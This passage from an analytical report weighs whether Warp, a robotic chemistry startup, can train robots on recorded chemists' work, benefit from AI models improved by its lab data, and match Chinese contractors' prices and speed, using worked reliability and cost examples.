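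With only information about its own joints, the robot erased an average of 27% of the ink. Adding a camera raised this to 56%, and adding touch raised it to 72%. These averages are over 12 trials, and the results varied widely from trial to trial. Without touch, the robot often pressed too lightly or lost its hold on the sponge. Touch fixed those problems, but the robot still missed parts of the markings, probably because of small errors in estimating the hand's position, converting it to joint positions and calibrating the cameras.

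*GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) used equipment even more like Warp's, a head-mounted camera and a glove that measures finger bending and fingertip force. The robot had to grasp and hold a plastic cup. Its policy failed in all 15 attempts when it received only images, and succeeded in all 25 when it also received the hand's position. Adding fingertip-force data did not change the success rate, but it reduced the robot's typical grip force from 2.55 to 1.20 newtons.

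That result shows what pressure-sensing gloves can add to video. A camera can show a chemist's fingers around a vial but not whether they are holding it gently or about to crack it. Force also matters when a chemist tightens a cap, pushes a needle through a rubber seal or feels a syringe plunger begin to stick. Video may barely show the force in these cases, so a robot trained on video alone would have to guess it.

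Much of a chemist's manual skill may still be lost in the transfer to a robot. Both experiments used robot hands with several fingers, but Warp has not said what kind of hand or gripper its arms will use. A simple two-jaw gripper cannot hold a flask and turn its stopper at the same time, so Warp might have to use two arms or redesign the stopper. Sarusi's glove measured only force pressing straight into the fingertips, not the sideways force that signals that an object is slipping. The cup always stood in the same marked place, and the arm followed a fixed path.

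Cameras have trouble too, because a hand often hides its own fingertips, and Yin and colleagues found that this made hand tracking much less accurate. A lab recording would also miss some of a chemist's reasons. If the chemist stops adding a reagent because the flask feels warm, the video shows only a pause. Unless another sensor records the temperature, a robot could learn to pause at the same point without learning why.

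A robot also has to learn what to do when something goes wrong. Recordings of experienced chemists working smoothly would contain few examples of dropped caps or misplaced tubes, so Warp would also need to record people making and correcting mistakes. Robots can already adjust to some disruptions. In *Compact Task-Aligned Imitation Learning for Laboratory Automation* (2026), a researcher moved a test tube while a robot was cleaning it, and the robot adjusted its movements and continued.

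Existing robot data offers limited help with laboratory work because it comes mainly from households and tabletops. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *LabVLA* that it rarely includes pipettes, centrifuges or transparent liquids. Because real recordings are expensive to collect, they trained a robot-control model largely on simulated lab work. In simulation, the model completed about 71% of tasks in familiar settings and 70% in unfamiliar ones. The simulated liquid in their training data was a colored shape that moved from one vessel to another whenever a pour counted as successful, so a robot could not learn from it how a thick liquid drips or how much stays behind. Warp's recordings of real chemistry could supply this information.

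Robots may prove more useful for some tasks than others. Onepot and the pipetting-robot experiments made their compounds by dissolving the solids, standardizing the vials and choosing reactions that suit machines, rather than by copying a chemist's hand movements. Excelsior Sciences, a rival, is developing its own machine-friendly chemistry. *AI chemistry platform could 'reshore drug discovery & materials manufacturing'*, a Chemical Industry Journal article about the company, says that earlier attempts at automation failed because they copied the traditional way of working. Excelsior has an interest in that conclusion, but the results so far give it some support.

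The case for having robots imitate chemists is that redesign can't remove every awkward task. Someone still has to scrape a sticky solid from a flask, free a jammed cap or load a crude product onto a column, and customers will sometimes need a reaction that doesn't suit the standard equipment. A robot that learned only these tasks could extend a fixed system to chemistry that now requires a person.

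### How small failure rates add up

A synthesis consists of many physical operations, and one serious mistake can spoil it. If each operation succeeds with probability *p* and failures are independent, the chance that all *n* operations succeed is *pⁿ*. Ten operations that are each 96% reliable all succeed about 66% of the time. Raising the reliability of each operation to 99% increases that to about 90%.

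A single reaction might take ten operations, such as opening two vials, transferring their contents, closing a cap and moving the mixture to a heater. A compound made in six reactions would then need about 60 operations. If each operation worked 99% of the time, only 55% of such syntheses would finish without a failure. To reach 90%, each operation would have to work about 99.8% of the time.

Robots can be much more reliable if they notice mistakes and try again. For example, a robot that misses a vial can reach for it again because the vial is still on the rack. Suppose *p* is the chance that a single attempt at an operation succeeds, and *d* is the share of failures that the robot both notices and can safely retry once. The reliability of each operation is then *p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*. If *p* is 96% and *d* is 90%, reliability rises to about 99.5%.

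| Basic reliability | Failures the robot notices and retries | All 10 operations succeed | All 60 operations succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | None | 66% | 9% |
| 96% | Half | 81% | 28% |
| 96% | Nine in ten | 95% | 72% |
| 99% | None | 90% | 55% |
| 99% | Half | 95% | 74% |
| 99% | Nine in ten | 99% | 94% |

A robot that fails 4% of the time but catches nine in ten of its mistakes does better over ten operations than one that fails 1% of the time and catches none. Warp could therefore gain as much from cameras, scales and pressure sensors that detect errors as from more precise arms. Core Memory's *A Hundred Robots Are Running A Bio Lab* describes sensors at the startup Medra that detect when a pipette has missed a pick-up, after which the software sends an alert. The sensors also record the angle and depth of every pipette tip, which could help staff find the cause if an experiment later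 fails.

The number of failures also determines how much human help a lab needs. Making 300 analogs in six steps each would take about 18,000 operations. At 99% reliability, roughly 180 would fail, so over a 20-week project a person would have to deal with about two failures each working day. If the robot could correct nine in ten by itself, about one a week would remain. At 96% reliability with no retries, there would be about seven a day, and O'Shei warns that such interventions would quickly reduce an automated lab's profit margin.

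Failures are not always independent. A pump that drifts out of calibration can give the wrong dose to every vial in a rack, and a retry with the same pump would repeat the error. Nexithon Technologies lists drifting equipment among the problems Warp will have to manage. Regular test runs with a known reaction can reveal such a fault before it ruins a customer's batch.

If two molecules do not react under the chosen conditions, repeating the procedure perfectly will only give the same result. A retry has to change the conditions, as VibeSyn did when it replaced the solvent and base in the fifth catharanthine step. Each new set of conditions takes more time and starting material, and sometimes none work. About half of the building blocks in the Moonshot's amide library gave low yields, which better robotic arms would not have improved.

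Some mistakes also destroy material that the robot cannot replace immediately. If it drops the only vial before the sixth reaction, it has to repeat the first five. A lab can limit this loss by setting aside part of each intermediate. If it set aside a fifth after each of the first five reactions, the robot would have to repeat one or two reactions after a late accident instead of five, but only about a third of the material would reach the final step.

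## Would the lab's data make AI better at chemistry?

Data from a lab like Warp's would probably help AI predict which reactions will work, because published records are a poor guide. It is less certain to help AI predict which analogs will make good drugs, because the most useful results for that come from customers' confidential projects, and what a model learns from one project may not apply to the next.

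Weil attributes AI's limited effect on laboratory science to models not having seen enough experimental data, which is probably only part of the reason. In two recent OpenAI projects, general-purpose models improved laboratory procedures once their suggestions could be tested. The models read the results between rounds, and the published accounts do not attribute the gains to retraining. This suggests that access to a lab may matter more than more training data for some problems.

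### How experiments could train a model

Suppose Warp wants a model that predicts yield, the amount of product a reaction gives as a share of the maximum possible. For each reaction, the lab records the starting materials, the conditions and the measured yield. Software compares the model's prediction with the measured yield and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. After many passes through the records, the staff test the model on reactions that were not in those records. The most relevant test uses molecules unlike those in the training records, since a customer's next analog is usually new.

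The lab can then use the model to choose experiments. If the model gives a reaction a probability *p* of working, the expected information from running it is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits. A reaction with even odds provides one bit, and one with a 90% chance of success provides about 0.47 on average. A lab that wants a better model should therefore run many reactions whose outcomes it can't predict. Customers are paying for compounds and would rather the lab chose reactions that will probably work, so Warp may have to pay for some of the most informative experiments itself.

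A general language model can also use results without changes to its weights if someone includes them in its prompt. This is quicker than training and works with a few hundred results. But the model retains nothing from the project, so the lab has to store the results and supply them again next time.

Warp's plan could involve models for three purposes, and each needs different records.

| What the model learns | What the lab has to record | Where else the lesson applies |
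|---|---|---|
| Which reactions will work | Starting materials, amounts, solvent, catalyst, temperature, time, vessel, yield and by-products, for failures as well as successes | Other customers' molecules with similar reacting groups |
| Which analogs will have good properties | Structure, test results and exact test methods, for poor compounds as well as good ones | Solubility and breakdown in the liver: many programs. Potency: mostly the same target or related ones |
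| How to carry out a procedure | Video, glove and instrument readings, with notes on what went wrong | The same task on similar equipment, whatever the molecule |

Reaction records also have to distinguish chemical failures from mechanical ones. If a faulty pump delivers half the catalyst and nobody notices, the model may wrongly learn that two molecules do not react.

The DNDI-6510 project shows why property data is harder to reuse. Its chemists found that liver enzymes attacked an exposed carbon atom, which could help predict the breakdown of a cancer drug with a similar carbon. But their measurements of potency against a coronavirus enzyme would be little use for that drug. Nexithon Technologies says a model trained on one customer's program may not work as well on another's. Warp would need data from many programs and reaction types to overcome this.

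Better property predictions could still save customers money by letting them order fewer analogs. But O'Shei, who supports using experiments to generate data, argues that a model's ability to propose structures is rarely the main constraint on discovery. If that is right, Warp would gain more at first from predicting how to make molecules customers have already chosen.

### Why published chemistry is a poor guide

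Chemists have published millions of reactions, but mostly the ones that worked. If the literature contains 50 successful examples of a reaction on a certain kind of molecule, chemists might have tried it 60 times or 600 times. The published record would look the same in both cases, although the reaction is dependable in the first and nearly useless in the second. A model trained only on successes cannot learn how often the reaction fails.

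Papers also leave out details that affect the result, such as those VibeSyn had to fill in for its catharanthine route. A chemist can often guess a missing temperature or adjust the reaction time while watching the flask. But when training data lacks these details, two reactions can look identical and have different yields.

The third problem is that chemists tend to choose reagents they know, that colleagues recommend or that are already on the shelf. Jia, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic machine learning*, measured this habit for a family of metal-oxide crystals that form around amines. They found that 17% of the amines accounted for 79% of the reported compounds. They then ran 548 randomly chosen experiments and found no correlation between an amine's popularity and success. The study covered inorganic crystals,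 not drug molecules, but drug chemists have the same reasons to stay with familiar reagents.

If most chemists use the same solvent out of habit, a model can score well by always predicting that solvent, without learning any chemistry. Beker and colleagues (2022) tested for this in *Machine Learning May Sometimes Simply Capture Literature Popularity Trends*. They collected more than 10,000 published examples of Suzuki coupling, one of the most widely used reactions in drug discovery, and trained several kinds of model to choose the solvent and base. None did significantly better than picking the conditions that chemists reported most often.

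Drug companies' private records include more failures, but they may not be much easier to use. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Michelle Lee, founder of the lab-robotics startup Medra, says the industry runs millions of experiments a year and cannot feed most of the data back into AI development. Medra sells a remedy, so Lee has a commercial interest in the claim.

### How much better data helps

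Saebi, Nan and colleagues (2023) make the clearest comparison in *On the use of real-world datasets for reaction yield prediction*. They trained the same type of model on two datasets for a reaction that joins an amine to a ring. A robot produced one dataset by running nearly every combination of a small group of ingredients, almost 4,000 reactions in all. The other contained 781 reactions from the electronic notebooks of chemists at AstraZeneca.

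The model explained more than 90% of the variation in yield in the robot's data but failed to make useful predictions on the notebook data. The notebook set was smaller and also far more varied. It included hundreds of different amines and ring compounds, with enough solvents, bases and catalyst parts for more than 400 million possible combinations, so most of its reactions had no similar reaction for the model to learn from. The robot's set used a single amine, so the high score shows that a model can fill gaps within a well-covered range of reactions, not that it can predict reactions of unfamiliar molecules.

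This is a problem for Warp because its customers' orders will produce data more like the notebook's than the robot's grid. Each customer will want different molecules, and Warp will try a few conditions on each until one works. Even if chemists record every detail, the results may be too scattered to train a good model until Warp has a great many of them. Warp could fill the gaps with its own planned experiments, such as running one reaction on 300 varied building blocks under several sets of conditions.

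Jia and colleagues' results support that approach. Models trained on a small set of randomly chosen experiments outperformed models trained on a larger set that people had chosen. A lab that can afford to run reactions no customer has ordered may therefore learn more from fewer experiments.

For drug properties, the largest test is MELLODDY, a project in which ten drug companies trained models together without sharing their data with one another. Heyndrickx and colleagues describe it in *MELLODDY: Cross-pharma Federated Learning at Unprecedented Scale* (2023). The companies' combined data covered more than 21 million molecules and 2.6 billion measurements. Every company's models improved overall, and the results suggested that they could also predict reliably for a wider range of molecules.

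The gains were largest for safety tests and for how the body handles a drug, which would make sense if data on these properties carries over between drug programs better than data on potency. But each addition of data helped less as the total grew. At 1,500 compounds a year, the output assumed earlier for ten chemists, Warp would need 14,000 years to make 21 million molecules. It can't compete on the number of molecules, so any advantage would have to come from more complete records or from measurements that the large companies lack.

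### Two closed-loop experiments

In a closed loop, a model designs experiments, a lab runs them, and the results go back to the model before it designs more. OpenAI tried this with Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company whose robotic lab can take instructions through software. They used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the goal of making a fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible.

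GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts for each mixture. Software rejected any design the lab could not carry out, and robots prepared the rest in plates with 384 small wells, usually making four copies of each. After about 20 hours, an instrument measured how brightly each well glowed, which showed how much protein it contained. Over six months and six rounds, the lab tested about 36,000 mixtures.

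The best one made protein at $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best result another research group had published. It also made 27% more protein per liter. Smith and colleagues used the other group's prices for the main ingredients, which makes the costs comparable, but they took its result from the publication. The comparison also doesn't show how well an ordinary optimization program would have done with the same robots.

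How much of the gain came from the data is unclear. The largest jump came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 also received internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. By then the staff had also improved the bacterial extract and the DNA. The second round is better evidence that the data helped. With the first round's results, GPT-5 found cheaper mixtures that made similar amounts of protein, although the lab tested fewer than a quarter as many mixtures as in the first round. More attempts therefore can't explain the improvement, but more accurate dispensing, which the staff introduced during the first round, may have contributed.

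That repair shows that data quality can depend on people. At first, identical mixtures on the same plate gave results that varied by more than 40%. After staff diluted some ingredients and replaced others that were coming out of solution, the typical variation fell to 17%. A model trained on the early results would have learned partly from dispensing errors.

The vessel mattered even more. The cheapest mixture made 3.04 grams of protein per liter in a small tube but only 0.29 in a 384-well plate, probably because less oxygen reached it. Another mixture made more than twice as much as the cheapest one in the plate but slightly less in the tube. A record that omitted the vessel would have been misleading about which mixture was better.

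The result only partly carries over to drug synthesis. All the mixtures were liquids that made the same protein in one step, and a flash of light was enough to measure the product. In lead optimization, each analog is a different product, often needs several reactions, and has to be purified before most tests. Even within biology, when the researchers used one of their best mixtures to make 12 other proteins, only six appeared in quantities large enough to see on a standard gel. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the use of a single protein and a single production system among its limitations.

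OpenAI's second project, with Molecule.one, dealt with synthesis directly. Molecule.one's automated lab runs reactions in volumes of a few millionths of a liter. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes using GPT-5.4 to try to improve Chan-Lam coupling, a reaction that had worked poorly in the COVID Moonshot's trials. The model chose a difficult version that attaches sulfonamides, chemical groups found in many medicines, and suggested adding a mild oxidant such as TEMPO.

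The lab ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. It compared ten oxidants on many combinations of starting materials, and TEMPO stood out. In the second round, the system found that a much cheaper related compound worked almost as well.

| Measure | Before | With the improved conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Average yield | 16.6% | 25.2% |
| Reactions with yields above 30% | 15.6% | 37.5% |

If a customer ordered 40 such compounds, about six would pass the 30% mark under the old conditions and 15 under the new ones. A chemist would still have to work on the other 25. Chemists then repeated 14 of the combinations by hand at normal laboratory scale. Yields rose in 11 of them and more than doubled in eight, so the tiny wells are unlikely to explain the improvement.

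This experiment is stronger evidence for Warp's plan than the protein experiment, because an improved reaction can help any customer whose molecule needs it. It also took only three months. But besides loading the machines, people chose four proposals to test from the thousands the model had generated, and removed a solvent that might have reacted with some of the oxidants. OpenAI does not claim that the method will work for other reactions.

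Neither project supports the strongest version of Weil's argument, that models need training on new laboratory data before they can be useful. GPT-5.4 suggested TEMPO before the lab had run any reactions for the project, and GPT-5 proposed several of the ingredients behind the previous protein record before it had seen the paper. Both models produced useful suggestions without the new data, but lab tests were needed to find out which were right. Training on the results might improve the suggestions, and Smith and colleagues say they generated enough data for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. To show that this training helps, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without it, on reactions new to both versions.

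### Who would own the lessons

Ten chemists who together make 1,500 compounds a year, with six reactions per compound, would run about 9,000 reactions a year, nearly as many as OpenAI and Molecule.one ran in their project. The records of those reactions would belong partly or wholly to customers, depending on their contracts. A competitor that obtained a customer's structures and test results could skip months of work.

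According to Ramesh, Warp says customers will keep control of their drug programs. This does not settle whether Warp can train a model on the reactions that produced a customer's molecule, or use that model for a competitor. A customer would also want to know whether it could withdraw its data later. Even if Warp deleted the files, it might have to retrain the model to remove their influence.

An expert may recognize a company's project from a molecule's structure alone, so taking the customer's name off the records would not be enough to keep the project secret. A shared model can also leak information, even if nobody outside Warp sees the records. If it predicts the yield of one unusual molecule with far more confidence than the yields of similar molecules, a competitor might guess that Warp has already made it. Warp could reduce these risks in several ways, but each would make the data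 less useful or harder to use.

| Approach | Benefit to the customer | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each customer | Competitors gain nothing from its data | Each model may have only a few hundred compounds to learn from |
| Sharing only the part of the molecule near the new bond | Most of the structure stays secret | The model misses distant groups that interfere with the reaction |
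| Waiting until the customer's patent application is public | Structures stay secret while they are most sensitive | The data arrives late, and abandoned projects may never become public |
| Federated learning | Raw data stays on the customer's computers | Companies have to run a complex shared system |

MELLODDY used federated learning. Each company trained a copy of the shared model on its own computers and sent back only the changes to the weights. The system combined the changes from all ten companies before updating the shared model, so no company could see another's contribution. Each company also kept the final part of its model private, which hid what its tests measured.

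Drug companies used federated learning to avoid handing over their structures, but Warp has to know a structure to make it. Its customers would rely on contracts and internal controls to keep their information from competitors, much as they do with any contractor. Federated learning would be more useful if Warp wanted to learn from test results that customers already hold, including those from other laboratories.

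Warp could avoid much of the difficulty by starting with reaction data. It can buy ordinary building blocks, react them in planned combinations and keep all the results, as the Molecule.one project did on a large scale. It would not need customers' consent, and the experiments could fill the gaps left by scattered orders. Warp would have to pay for this work without selling the products, but its $215 million could fund it for a time. Property data would be harder to get this way, because the most informative molecules are often those customers have designed and want to keep secret.

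## Could a robotic American lab match Chinese prices and speed?

A robotic lab in California could probably make analogs more cheaply than American chemists working by hand, but matching Chinese prices would be much harder. In this section's worked example, which uses assumed costs, the robotic lab becomes cheaper than an American team once it runs at about a third of its capacity. To match a Chinese team, it has to run at 83% of capacity, with three-quarters of its syntheses succeeding. Robots would speed up only part of each design cycle, because chemists also spend much of it waiting for building blocks and test results.

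### What contractors charge

Contractors rarely publish their FTE rates, and the most specific public comparison is more than ten years old. At a conference covered by Outsourced Pharma (2015), the moderator said a year of one person's work would probably cost "well north of $200,000" in the United States and less than $100,000 in China. These prices were for process development, in which chemists prepare a route for larger-scale production, and discovery rates may have differed.

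An older Credit Suisse estimate, reported in Fierce Biotech's *The low cost of doing business in China*, put the gap much wider, with a research scientist's total cost at about $30,000 a year in China and $250,000 to $300,000 in the United States. Those are employers' costs, while the 2015 figures are customers' prices, so comparing them doesn't show how quickly the gap has closed. Some of the difference between cost and price may be profit, which a Chinese contractor could give up to keep a customer.

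Warp also has to compete with Indian contractors. Frost & Sullivan's *Independent Market Assessment of the Global and Indian CRDMO Market* (2024) puts the 2023 cost of outsourced manufacturing at 50% of the American level in the Asia-Pacific region and 40% in India. This is weak evidence about discovery chemistry, because the figures cover manufacturing and the Indian contractor Sai published the assessment for its own share offering. But if discovery chemistry follows a similar pattern, a biotech that leaves China for political reasons can move to India without paying more.

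The size of the American premium is also unclear. Nexithon Technologies reports that Warp's co-founder Solomon Reisberg has described how much more small US contractors charge than overseas ones, but its commentary neither quotes him nor gives a figure. A sheet of supportive quotations from WuXi AppTec (2024) includes an estimate that its services would cost about 25% more elsewhere, and that an abrupt move would delay American biotechs by at least a year or two. WuXi chose the quotation to discourage Congress from restricting it, yet 25% is far less than the gap between the 2015 rates, possibly because "elsewhere" includes India.

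Comparing FTE rates isn't enough, because a chemist who works for half the price but delivers half as many compounds saves the customer nothing. Peter Meltzer, who ran the American contractor Organix, told GEN (2009) that such costs alone were "of limited relevance". Most CROs nevertheless charge FTE rates for drug discovery, according to Chemistry World's *Could cheap CRO rates threaten to destabilise biotech?*, so customers also pay for failed work.

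One Chinese contractor, ChemPartner, publishes its output. Its *Integrated discovery chemistry, from target to IND* advertises more than 12 reactions per chemist per week, enough to attempt four compounds if each takes three reactions, or two if each takes six. The company also has more than 100 chemists making PROTACs, large molecules that cause a cell to destroy a chosen protein. They deliver more than 1,000 compounds a year, or roughly ten each. At $100,000 a year per chemist, the labor in each PROTAC would cost about $10,000. If a chemist made four simpler compounds every week without a failure, the labor in each would cost about $500. A price per compound is therefore hard to judge without knowing how difficult the compounds were to make.

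### The cost of one delivered compound

A simple formula makes the comparison fairer:

Cost per delivered compound = (yearly labor + equipment depreciation + facilities) ÷ compounds delivered + materials per delivered compound

Compounds delivered = capacity × utilization × success rate

Depreciation spreads the price of equipment over the years the lab expects to use it. Capacity is the number of compounds the lab could attempt in a year if it were never idle, and utilization is the share of that capacity it uses. The success rate is the share of attempts that give the customer the right compound, pure and in sufficient quantity. Failed attempts also consume materials, so the materials cost per delivered compound is the materials cost per attempt divided by the success rate.

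The next table applies the formula to three labs making compounds that each take three reactions. Every input is an assumption, and none comes from Warp.

| Assumption | Chinese team | American team | Robotic American lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 10 chemists | 10 chemists | 10 chemists, engineers and technicians |
| Yearly labor | $1 million | $2.5 million | $2 million |
| Yearly equipment depreciation | Included in FTE rate | Included in FTE rate | $2 million |
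| Yearly facilities | Included in FTE rate | Included in FTE rate | $1 million |
| Capacity, in attempts per year | 2,000 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Utilization | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Success rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Compounds delivered | 1,500 | 1,500 | 7,500 |
| Materials per attempt | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| **Cost per delivered compound** | **$867** | **$1,867** | **$867** |

For the Chinese team, $1 million divided by 1,500 compounds is $667. Materials add $200, which is $150 divided by 0.75.

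For the manual teams' labor costs, the example uses FTE rates of $100,000 and $250,000, based loosely on the 2015 prices. It bases their capacity on ChemPartner's 12 reactions a week and assumes that American chemists work at the same pace. Utilization is 100% because the customer pays for the chemists' whole year, and the contractor's rate already includes the cost of idle time between customers.

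The robotic lab's equipment costs $10 million and lasts five years. About $6 million pays for an ordinary laboratory, and the other $4 million buys 40 robotic stations at $100,000 each. The $6 million is within the $4 million to $8.5 million range that the vendor blog chem-contract.pages.dev gives for building and equipping 5,000 square feet, a weak source but useful for a rough estimate.

The least certain number is the capacity of 12,000 attempts, which requires each employee of the robotic lab to support six times as many attempts as a chemist at a bench. VibeSyn, the Chinese system that made catharanthine, needed about eight human interventions per reaction step. That ratio would be impossible if the American lab needed as many.

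The comparison also favors the robotic lab because the manual figures are prices, which include the contractor's profit, while the robotic figure covers only costs.

### Where the robotic lab breaks even

Most of the robotic lab's costs are fixed, so its cost per compound falls quickly as the lab gets busier or more reliable.

| Utilization | 60% of attempts succeed | 75% succeed | 90% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
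| 30% | $2,560 | $2,050 | $1,710 |
| 50% | $1,640 | $1,310 | $1,090 |
| 70% | $1,240 | $990 | $830 |
| 90% | $1,020 | $820 | $680 |
| **Needed to match the Chinese price** | **Impossible** | **83%** | **66%** |

The utilization the lab needs to break even under other assumptions is *F* ÷ [*K* × (*P* × *s* − *m*)], where *F* is its fixed yearly cost, *K* its capacity, *m* its materials cost per attempt, *s* its success rate and *P* the competing price. Under the assumptions above, the lab can't match the Chinese price even at full capacity if fewer than about 65% of its attempts succeed. In the pipetting-robot experiments described earlier, the success rate on longer routes ranged from 39% to 78%, with impure products counted as successes.

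Competing with American chemists is much easier. At a 75% success rate, the robotic lab matches their $1,867 at 33% utilization. If customers would pay 25% more than the Chinese price to keep the work in the United States, the lab would need 63% utilization. Warp could have a viable business among customers who insist on American chemistry long before it could compete with WuXi on price.

Paying people to fix the robots' failures could cancel the savings. At break-even, the lab attempts 10,000 compounds a year. If each compound takes three reactions and each reaction takes ten physical operations, the lab performs 300,000 operations. At 99% reliability, 3,000 of them would fail each year. If each failure took a person an hour to fix, that would be enough work for fewer than two people. At 96%, 12,000 would fail, enough work for almost seven. If Warp had to hire them in addition to the original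 ten, each compound would cost about $180 more. O'Shei likewise names unit cost against "manual overseas benches" as the test Warp has to pass.

The lab may also need more equipment. Core Memory describes about a hundred robotic arms at the startup Medra's biology lab, each beside a different instrument, with a small mobile robot carrying supplies between them. Under these assumptions, a chemistry lab with 100 stations instead of 40 would need another $6 million of equipment, which would add $160 to the cost of each compound at the same output.

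The largest omission is the cost of developing the technology. If Warp spent $20 million a year on robotics engineers, AI researchers and computing, recovering that from one lab's 7,500 compounds a year would add $2,667 to the cost of each compound. Spreading it over ten such labs would reduce that to $267, but they would have to sell 75,000 compounds a year, about 18% of what WuXi delivered in 2025.

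Warp has $215 million, so it can charge Chinese prices long before its costs are low enough to justify them. Ramesh says people will do most of the work at first, and during that time the American team in the example is a better guide to Warp's costs than the robotic lab. Selling that team's 1,500 compounds at the Chinese price would lose $1.5 million a year, which Warp could easily afford. A low price at launch would therefore be weak evidence that the robots work.

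### Keeping the robots busy

To deliver 7,500 compounds a year, Warp would need to serve 25 programs of 300 analogs each. Drug programs often stop without warning when a compound fails. If five of the 25 stopped and Warp could not replace them, its cost per compound would rise from $867 to about $1,030. A contractor that relies on human chemists has the same problem but can move them to other work or eventually reduce its staff, while a robotic lab's equipment loses value even when idle.

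American contractors have struggled to find enough of this work before. Albany Molecular, or AMRI, once employed large numbers of American organic chemists. When it cut its US discovery staff, its chief executive, Thomas D'Ambra, blamed "steep declines in demand for U.S. discovery offerings," according to a trade-magazine article quoted by Chemjobber (2012), in *AMRI*. AMRI had qualified people and established customers, so its difficulties suggest that being American was not enough of an advantage at the time, when customers had less reason to worry about relying on China than they do now.

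Strateos and Emerald Cloud Lab tried a different way of filling an American lab. They sold remote access to automated equipment, so scientists could specify experiments in software and have the lab run them. Their best-known projects had large institutional backers. Eli Lilly opened a robotic lab in San Diego with Strateos in 2020, and Carnegie Mellon University announced a $40 million lab with Emerald in 2021. A big partner can guarantee a lab some work, but its support doesn't show that many small customers would use the remaining capacity. No public figures show how busy these labs have been.

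*Heuristics for lab robotics, and where its future may go* (Mahajan, 2026) draws on conversations with Emerald's chief executive and the founder of Transcriptic, the company that became Strateos. One reader argued in a comment that demand is weak because remote labs do not fit how universities and drug companies organize their work. University groups, the reader wrote, often buy their own small bottles of a reagent even when sharing a larger one could halve the cost. This is one person's opinion, but it identifies a real difficulty in asking scientists to change how they run experiments.

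Buying from Warp would require much less of drug companies than using a remote lab. They already order analogs from contractors and receive finished compounds and test results, and they could buy the same thing from Warp without writing instructions for a robot. The remote labs' experience is therefore stronger evidence that expensive equipment is hard to keep busy than that customers wouldn't want Warp's service. Warp could reduce the risk of idle equipment by persuading a large drugmaker to reserve part of the lab's capacity. If one customer paid for half the attempts the example lab could make, Warp would need about ten more programs to break even, instead of 25.

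### What the robots do not replace

Even a fully automated lab has to buy chemicals, many of which may come from China. FDD (2026), an American research institute, found that nearly 41% of the key starting materials for US-approved drug ingredients have a Chinese supplier as their only source. Those are bulk materials for factories, while a discovery lab buys small amounts of much more varied building blocks and has other suppliers, including Ukraine's Enamine. But if tariffs or a dispute with China doubled the robotic lab's materials cost to $300 per attempt while the Chinese team still paid $150, the robotic lab could no longer match the Chinese team's price at a 75% success rate, even at full capacity.

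Waste also grows with output. At break-even, the lab runs up to 30,000 reactions a year. If each used half a liter of solvent, including solvent for purification, the lab would have to dispose of up to 15,000 liters a year. California wages and rents also affect what the lab pays for disposal, maintenance and deliveries, none of which the robots do.

The lab would also need skilled chemists to judge whether a route is worth attempting, work out why a reaction failed and decide whether to tell the customer to choose another molecule. In the example, the lab has ten employees, including those who maintain the robots, so it might have only four or five chemists for 25 programs. Each program would get about one day of a chemist's time a week. A customer used to five full-time chemists at a Chinese contractor might notice the difference when a synthesis ran into trouble.

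Customers also pay for biological testing. Suppose the tests for each compound cost $300 wherever the customer buys them. A lab that cut the price of synthesis by 20%, from $867 to $694, would reduce the combined bill by only about 15%. Warp also intends to automate testing, which could increase the saving, but customers will still need specialist tests and animal studies that its lab may not offer.

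### How much faster the work could go

In the earlier example, five chemists needed 30 weeks to make and test 300 analogs in ten rounds, each with two weeks of synthesis and one of testing. If a robotic lab could make each round's analogs in four working days, and testing still took five, the project would take 18 weeks.

A Chinese contractor could get most of that improvement by putting ten chemists on the project instead of five. They would make each round of compounds in five days, and the project would take 20 weeks. The amount of work would be the same, so the customer wouldn't have to pay much more if the contractor can use the chemists elsewhere while the tests run. A large contractor can add chemists quickly. In a promotional article by WuXi AppTec (2025), its co-chief executive Minzhang Chen says its more than 3,000 process chemists let it assign a team as soon as a customer is ready.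 Process chemists mostly prepare drugs for manufacturing, but the same advantage applies to discovery.

Small robotic labs have more trouble with sudden demand than large ones. When jobs arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, the wait depends on how busy the equipment is and how many machines can do the same job. Suppose a purification averages an hour and the machines are busy 80% of the time. In the standard textbook model, the average wait is about four hours in a lab with one purification machine and about 12 minutes in a lab with ten interchangeable ones.

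Warp therefore faces a conflict between price and speed. It has to keep its equipment busy to lower its costs, but customers' orders will then have to wait for any machine it has only one or two of. More machines would shorten the wait, but Warp would need more customers to pay for them. WuXi and ChemPartner face the same conflict, but it does them less harm because they are much larger. ChemPartner alone has more than 1,000 fume hoods, so a surge in one customer's orders need not delay another's.

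The delivery time of building blocks may matter more than the speed of the robots. Onepot's first order took 12 business days, most of them spent waiting for building blocks, so even instantaneous robots would have saved only a day or two. Warp could avoid much of that wait by keeping a large stock of common building blocks, though it would still have to order unusual ones. At an assumed $50 each, 10,000 building blocks would cost $500,000, a small expense for a company with $215 million.

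Shorter shipping times could give Warp an advantage with customers who test compounds in their own American laboratories. If international shipping and customs take five working days, they add ten weeks to a ten-round project. A courier could take compounds from South San Francisco to another Bay Area laboratory the same day. The advantage disappears when the customer buys both chemistry and testing from a Chinese contractor such as WuXi or ChemPartner, because the contractor then only has to send the results to the United States.

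### Chinese contractors can automate too

Warp's Chinese competitors are also adopting automation and AI. WuXi has automated its bioanalysis, and ChemPartner advertises AI for designing molecules and planning how to make them. XtalPi, a Shenzhen company that combines AI with robotic chemistry labs, is closer to Warp's plan. In 2023, the American drugmaker Eli Lilly agreed to a drug-discovery collaboration with XtalPi worth up to $250 million.

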